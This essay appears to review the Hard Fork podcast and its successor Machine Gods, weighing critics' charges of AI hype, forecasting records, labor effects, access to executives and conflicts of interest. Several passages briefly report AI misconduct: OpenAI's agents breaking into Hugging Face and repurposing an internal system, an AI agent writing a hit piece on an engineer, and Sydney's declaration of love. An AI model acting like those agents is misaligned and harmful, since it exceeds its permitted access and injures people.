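On July 25, 2025, the hosts gave part of a Hard Fork episode to their critics. The episode notes ask whether the show hypes AI too much and whether it downplays potential harms. These complaints can conflict, since someone who thinks AI is extremely powerful may find the show too relaxed about it. The hosts had asked five people, not including Marcus, for critiques: Merchant, Read, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the Times columnist Ross Douthat, and Claire Leibowicz, who leads work on AI and media integrity at the Partnership on AI.

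Merchant described the invitation in *On AGI, mass automation, and what the Luddites really fought against*, published in Blood in the Machine. He had already urged Roose and Newton to have more critics on the show. Roose joked that he would agree if he could brand Merchant with "FEEL THE AGI," and Merchant accepted on the condition that he could brand Roose with "THE LUDDITES WERE RIGHT." A producer then asked Merchant for a short critique.

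Gopnik's work shows that some of this criticism has little to do with doubting AI's importance. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology*, the discussion turned to whether AI is a real intelligence or a very sophisticated library. Read likes a similar comparison with the printing press, a major invention that nobody expects to become conscious and take over.

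In *Why I stopped listening to Hard Fork*, Long wrote that he started listening in late 2023, when he was new to AI, and learned a lot. By 2025 he heard "AI-boosterism" and complete confidence that AGI was imminent and would be good for humanity. To him, the July segment was a chance for the hosts to "bat off" criticism and explain why they had been right all along, and most of the critics' points did not come up again in later episodes.

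Long is one listener, and his claim that the hosts expected AGI to be good for humanity is hard to reconcile with Newton's "real and dangerous." But his practical complaint doesn't depend on anyone's view of AGI. If hosts hear from critics only once, in a segment about the show itself, they may not ask those critics' questions when they cover the next product launch.

### AI realism

Newton and Roose gave their fullest answer in October 2026, when they launched Machine Gods. They promised listeners "considered uncertainty" and wrote that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that they expected neither a preordained dystopia nor the utopia some boosters have promised. Bender and Read could agree with most of this answer, which also acknowledged that the first waves of AI had "yet to deliver the miracles that frontier-lab CEOs have promised."

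They were less generous about motives. They suggested that an academic who has spent a career promoting another approach to AI may have personal reasons to think the industry took a wrong turn. They named no one, but the description fits Marcus, who has argued for decades for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Bender and Hanna make the same argument about the labs, and neither version does much to settle whose claims about AI are right.

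The hosts also complained that journalists have incentives to ask what is bad about a technology and never "what could go right?" Newton made a similar point in 2021, when Marx brought up the press's soft early coverage of Uber. Newton replied that business journalism had not traditionally started by asking why something is bad. His regret over crypto doesn't seem to have changed that view.

### Were they right about what AI can do?

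Hype can mean overstating what AI can do, or overstating how much good it will do and how many people will benefit. The record to late 2026 favors the hosts on AI's abilities.

The writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The general public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 percent by September.

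METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. In March 2025, the month of Roose's column, that length was about an hour. METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. The figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. These are largely software tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about other work, such as nursing.

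Roose's claim that AI was bigger than most people understood has held up well. Newton was right that AI would improve, but his readers had asked him to avoid predictions, and Marcus complained, with some justification, that a prediction of unspecified improvement is hard to get wrong.

Marcus made riskier claims and got more wrong. In December 2024 he would have bet heavily that returns on LLMs were diminishing "now or very soon," and he had often speculated about a five-year slowdown. As evidence, he cited Google's Gemini 2, which had gained less than one point over its predecessor on one benchmark. The slowdown didn't come. He also wrote in his first reply that mathematical reasoning was nowhere near robustly solved, which was reasonable then but is badly out of date now. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed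 open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of results from AI.

Marcus's narrower claim was that more data and computing power would not be enough without new ideas. METR's numbers can't refute that, because they measure how well a system performs, not which methods improved it. Karpf had agreed with Marcus on this in 2024, when OpenAI was already promoting o1 as a way around problems that scale alone couldn't solve.

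Todd's scoring challenges critics who objected to taking the industry's word. Read wrote in 2025 that even the smartest insiders had little credibility on timelines, but over the period Todd scored, a reporter who trusted company leaders would have done better than one who trusted superforecasters. The scoring doesn't resolve Read's complaint about vocabulary, because readers still can't check a claim about "AGI" the way they can check a task length in hours.

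### Who has gained?

The evidence on AI's benefits is much more mixed, including for the business itself. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and by Todd's count they passed that in July, at $100 billion. Revenue that high rebuts the claim that too few people would pay, but not Ongweso's and Marcus's arguments about profits. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026), Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter but made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit the quarter before. Newton predicted a large and profitable industry, and so far there is clearer evidence that it is large than that it is profitable.

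Programming is the work AI does best, and the hosts have been especially enthusiastic about it. Newton and Roose said that when they got into "vibe-coding," or making software by describing it to an AI, many listeners wrote in to say they felt inspired to build things. But Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent and software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A 30 percent increase in releases is still large, and hard to reconcile with Bender's flat statement that the technology doesn't do what its makers claim, but it is much smaller than the increase in code would suggest.

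Better models don't answer Merchant's criticism and may strengthen it. He has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, and *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) describes employers using the technology as leverage to deskill and destabilize them. A more capable system gives an employer more leverage. In December 2026 the International Business Times reported that pay and benefits had fallen to 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter (*Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*). That put 2026 on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. The figure covers the whole economy, so it cannot show how much of the decline is due to AI.

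## Closeness to the AI companies, and how safety-focused listeners judged the show

By Roose's count, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had given *Hard Fork* seven interviews between them by June 2026. That isn't many for a show with 200 episodes, but all three came back at least once. Only a handful of people run a leading AI lab, so hosts who want them back have a reason to go easy on them, whether or not the hosts notice it.

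The executives also benefit, because a relaxed conversation with two funny hosts, under the name of the New York Times, makes a company's plans sound reasonable. Ed Zitron, who is suspicious of the plans themselves, argues in *Software Has Eaten The Media* that markets reward tech companies for endless growth whether or not their products are any good. He is criticizing the industry there rather than *Hard Fork*, but if he is right, an executive's vision of the future is partly a pitch to investors, and a host should ask about costs and customers, which a friendly interview might leave out. Asking only how the company will make superintelligence safe assumes that the company can build it.

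The hosts will need more guests than they did at the Times. Newton told Flynn and Fischer that one of the two weekly episodes of *Machine Gods* would focus on interviews, or about fifty a year. He also said that he and Roose chose NPR partly because radio reaches people involved in Washington policymaking. AI executives want to reach those people too, so the hosts may be able to bargain harder with them than before.

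### Who came on in the spring of 2026

The New York Times released 20 episodes of *Hard Fork* from February 6 to June 12, 2026. Two came from other Times podcasts, including Ezra Klein's interview with Jack Clark of Anthropic, which leaves 18 for a rough count of guests. The count below uses the episode notes up to April 3 and the episode titles after that, so it misses any later guest not named in a title.

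Of the 17 guests counted, eight were journalists or other writers. Two, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, run tech giants that build AI models. Two more, Matt Schlicht of Moltbook and Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lead businesses with a direct interest in AI. The other five were an academic economist, a management consultant, an engineer targeted by an AI agent's hit piece, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and the digital-rights lawyer Cindy Cohn.

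None of the 17 worked for OpenAI or Anthropic, but an earlier starting date would have changed that. Kottke.org's *posts about Casey Newton* mention the hosts' interview with Amanda Askell, the main author of the "constitution" that Anthropic uses to train Claude. That interview came out shortly before the count begins.

The categories are also crude. Sebastian Mallaby, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz all count as writers, but Mallaby discussed the three years he had spent with Hassabis and the people closest to Google DeepMind, while Farrow and Marantz discussed their investigation of Altman. Hosts who mainly wanted to book Altman again would probably have skipped that segment.

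None of the show's best-known critics is among the 17. Several guests did bring bad news about AI, presenting a survey of workers with "A.I. brain fry," an explanation of why chatbots write so badly, and a report on the AI-generated videos that YouTube shows to small children. The hosts were evidently willing to cover AI's failures, but at least that spring they gave less airtime to people who think the labs are wrong about what they are building.

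### Asking and pressing

Newton has responded to criticism about access by saying that he and Roose questioned executives about safety from the beginning. There is little reason to doubt this, but safety questions can be easy on the guest. A lab that presents itself as careful will welcome the chance to explain how careful it is. A harder question is about something specific the guest would rather not discuss, such as a promise the company dropped or a test its model failed. Even then, a lot depends on how the host responds to the first evasive answer.

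Access sometimes gives critics evidence they could not have found on their own. Kevin Scott, one of Microsoft's top executives, admitted to Roose that he could not explain Sydney's declaration of love, and anyone arguing that the company released a system it did not understand can now quote him.

The hosts can also cite guests who disagreed with the labs. They interviewed Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is skeptical of many of the industry's claims. They also staged a debate between Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and lead author of *AI 2027*, and Sayash Kapoor, Narayanan's co-author on the book *AI Snake Oil*. A debate like that is better than a segment in which critics assess the show, because it is about AI and each side has to answer the other.

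Their choice of guests for the second episode of *Machine Gods* is even better evidence. In the show's first week, they let two safety researchers whom OpenAI had just fired tell their side of the story, even though the show would soon need interviews with lab executives. That was a risk, though perhaps a modest one, since the story was already big news and OpenAI may want to reach the NPR audience badly enough to appear on the show anyway.

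In his farewell to *Hard Fork*, Newton wrote that he and Roose were "steeped in Silicon Valley founder culture" and that he had found it "quite contagious." He was explaining why they had started a company, not admitting to soft interviews. But a host who doesn't depend on any particular guest can still see the industry much as its founders do. Newton and Roose live among founders, admire some of them and have now become founders themselves, so they might ask friendly questions because those are the ones that occur to them, rather than to win bookings, as some critics suspect.

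Live events add a commercial reason to book executives. The Times held two sold-out *Hard Fork* shows in San Francisco, and Nadella was a guest at the one in 2026. A famous chief executive helps sell tickets, and people who paid for a fun evening may not enjoy watching the hosts grill one. Cohn also appeared that night, so the show was not simply a showcase for Microsoft. But live events are part of the business plan for *Machine Gods*, and Roose and Newton now own the business.

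### Newton's fiancé and the Times's lawsuit

The conflict of interest that critics mention most is Newton's relationship with a software engineer at Anthropic. According to Platformer's *Ethics policy*, the engineer, then Newton's boyfriend, found the job on his own and started in January 2025, and Anthropic did not know about the relationship when he applied. It also states that he does not act as a source or pass on confidential information, and that he does not work on the product and policy questions that Newton mainly covers. The two live together and share household expenses but otherwise keep separate finances. They got engaged in February 2026.

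Newton tells readers about this often. He emails the policy to new subscribers, links to it in every edition, and puts a link at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if the column never mentions Anthropic. Probably few independent newsletters have stricter rules than Platformer, which also refuses advertising and paid consulting and speaking work from companies it covers, and pays its own way to their events.

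Newton holds no individual stocks, but he does not say whether his fiancé has shares in Anthropic, as engineers at AI companies commonly do. If his fiancé does, the couple's financial future depends in part on the company's value, and "separate finances" will be less reassuring once they are married. The disclosure rules are also written for a newsletter, where readers can click on a link, while podcast listeners hear a sentence or two at most.

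The New York Times also had a conflict of interest, because it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, accusing them of using its articles without permission to train AI models. Unlike the conflict alleged in the access charge, the lawsuit gave the hosts' employer a reason to be hard on two of the most powerful companies in AI. Neither host controlled the suit, and a newspaper's lawyers do not normally tell its podcasters what to say, but listeners were entitled to know about it.

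Both conflicts of interest applied in early 2026, when the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the company's refusal to let the government use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's systems, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk." A few hours later, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached its own agreement with the Pentagon. *Hard Fork* covered the dispute in four episodes in a row, from February 20 to March 6. Both interests favored Anthropic, since Newton's household depended partly on a salary from the company and the newspaper that published the show was suing OpenAI.

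That does not make the coverage wrong. The right question was whether the dispute was a political vendetta or the two companies' terms really differed, and the notes for the March 1 episode include it. Anthropic may also have had the better case. But listeners who thought the hosts sounded sympathetic to Anthropic could not tell from the disclosures whether that was because of the facts or the relationship.

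Disclosure keeps Platformer readers from being surprised by the relationship later, and it lets them discount what Newton writes about Anthropic. But they can't know how much to discount it, and they can't see the stories he decided not to pursue. A large newspaper would usually give the story to someone else. Newton can't easily do that at a newsletter he owns, because he covers AI and Anthropic is one of the most important AI companies. It would be more practical on the podcast, where Roose could handle the Anthropic interviews alone.

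### The money behind *Machine Gods*

After leaving the Times, Roose and Newton no longer worked for a party to the lawsuit, but they had to raise money. *Casey Newton and Kevin Roose Launch 'Machine Gods' AI Podcast With NPR* (2026) lists three backers: Emerson Collective, the Hewlett Foundation and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. In 2017, Emerson Collective, Laurene Powell Jobs's investment and philanthropy company, bought a majority stake in *The Atlantic*, where Roose now works. The hosts wrote that funders "will have no influence on our editorial decisions." They expect to make money from ads, live events and occasional merchandise.

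Tarbell is the backer most closely connected to AI. It has a program to fund newsrooms, media ventures and series about AI through the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Its first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods* (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*). NPR, the show's distributor, is getting a separate $250,000.

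None of the three backers is an AI lab. But Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, described Tarbell as close to the AI safety movement, and Tarbell's funding supports this. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in donations since 2022. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work, gave 89 percent of that. Another 8 percent came from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long warned that AI could cause a catastrophe and who led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021.

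Someone who thinks fears about AI are overblown could therefore reverse the access charge and argue that the hosts have a reason to sound alarmed, because the show's funders want the public to take AI risk seriously. The promise of editorial independence answers part of this objection. But a funder that never asks for changes can still choose journalists whose views it already likes, and those journalists know what sort of work got them the money.

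Newton also had an earlier connection to Tarbell. Creative Writing News, a website for writers, listed him on a panel of journalists judging applications for Tarbell's reporting grants while he was still co-hosting *Hard Fork*. The listing is for a different round of grants, and nothing in it suggests he had any part in the decision to fund his own show. It does show that the field is small enough for a well-known AI reporter to judge grant applications for a foundation one year and receive its money another year without anyone breaking a rule.

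Advertising could also become awkward. Platformer turns away ads from companies it covers, but *Machine Gods* is a separate business and NPR sells its ads. A show entirely about AI will appeal to AI companies as advertisers, so listeners have reason to ask whether Newton's Platformer rule applies there. In *'Machine Gods,' NPR's new podcast about AI, is a unique business deal*, NPR's public editor contrasted the deal with NPR's own "cautious and deliberate" adoption of AI (McBride, 2026).

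### Podcasts the industry owns

These conflicts look small next to those of some other AI podcasts. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*, published in December 2026, Kyle Paoletta describes shows made by and for AI insiders. OpenAI bought *TBPN*, a daily show about tech and markets, in the spring of 2026 for more than $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that has committed billions of dollars to AI startups, produces *The a16z Show*. Four prominent venture capitalists host *All-In*.

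Paoletta's best example concerns Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and tweeted that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade." *All-In* responded within three days with an episode called "AI Kills Everybody or Doomer Psyop?" One host, David Sacks, said that Coxon had offered no new evidence and that "this is all just vibes." Another, Chamath Palihapitiya, suggested that Coxon was part of a broad effort to sink the AI industry.

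Sacks had a point about evidence, since a resignation proves only that someone was worried enough to resign. But the hosts of *All-In* moved quickly from what Coxon had said to who might be behind it. Roose and Newton wrote in their launch statement that they would take such warnings seriously, and they put the two former OpenAI researchers on the air. Listeners who wanted to know what frightened people inside the labs would have learned more from *Hard Fork* than from *All-In*.

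That is a low bar, though, because critics of *Hard Fork* compare it with the rest of the New York Times, not with a show that belongs to OpenAI. Paoletta's article also includes a case that ownership can't explain. Dwarkesh Patel runs his own podcast, which has more than 1.4 million YouTube subscribers. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Patel was more interested in how they had done it than in the legal questions or the public alarm. He compared the agents turning an internal system into a message board to Philip II of Macedon assembling the army that Alexander the Great later led into Persia.

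Newton's joke about the same incident, that the agents might have been "co-founding a message board", has a little of the same detachment. He and Roose later treated the attack seriously at *Machine Gods*. But Patel's monologue shows that a host whom no lab pays can still find the technology so interesting that he overlooks the people it might hurt. Critics have the same worry about Roose and Newton, and it would remain even if Newton's fiancé changed jobs.

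### What safety-focused people made of the hosts

Zvi Mowshowitz had mixed views on the Sydney story, but he was judging Roose's article rather than the podcast. He had similarly mixed views on AI journalism as a whole in a November 2025 review of Tarbell, which Manifund reproduces. "We do in general need better journalism," he wrote, but he was unsure the field needed more money, because there was already more tech reporting every day than he could use.

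Tarbell judged Roose and Newton more favorably when it made their show its first grant. People who give money to reduce AI risk could have backed a gloomier program, but they chose two hosts who tell reporters, "We are not doomers" (slang for people who expect AI to end in catastrophe). The two fired researchers also trusted the hosts with their story, although people in a public fight with a former employer often talk to anyone with a large audience.

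A listener worried about AI safety might also object to the tone of *Hard Fork*. The episode of May 15, 2026 opened with a segment called "A.I. Safety Is So Back," continued with an interview with Arora titled "Mythos Mayhem," and ended with Hot Mess Express, a comic tour of the week's tech embarrassments. That mix may seem grotesque to someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people, but it may also be why people who would never choose a program about AI safety heard one that week. Paoletta cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 86 percent of respondents wanted AI companies to follow independent safety standards even if that slowed development, but an audience that broad will not listen to a lecture about extinction every week.

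In their launch statement, the hosts defend the lighter approach by saying they have had their "doomer moments" but have always resisted being "doomer journalists," because coverage that makes room only for panic leaves people feeling hopeless. That reason concerns listeners' feelings and has no bearing on whether the warnings are true. The hosts also say the people giving those warnings "have been right about a lot of things for a long time," and they promise to be honest about the danger even when it is "mostly a bummer."

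The hosts can keep their commitments to be honest and to avoid making people feel hopeless as long as the news is mixed. If the news gets much worse, an honest episode may make people feel hopeless, and the hosts will have to decide which commitment matters more. Safety-focused listeners would want them to choose honesty, and many would add that honesty need not lead to despair.
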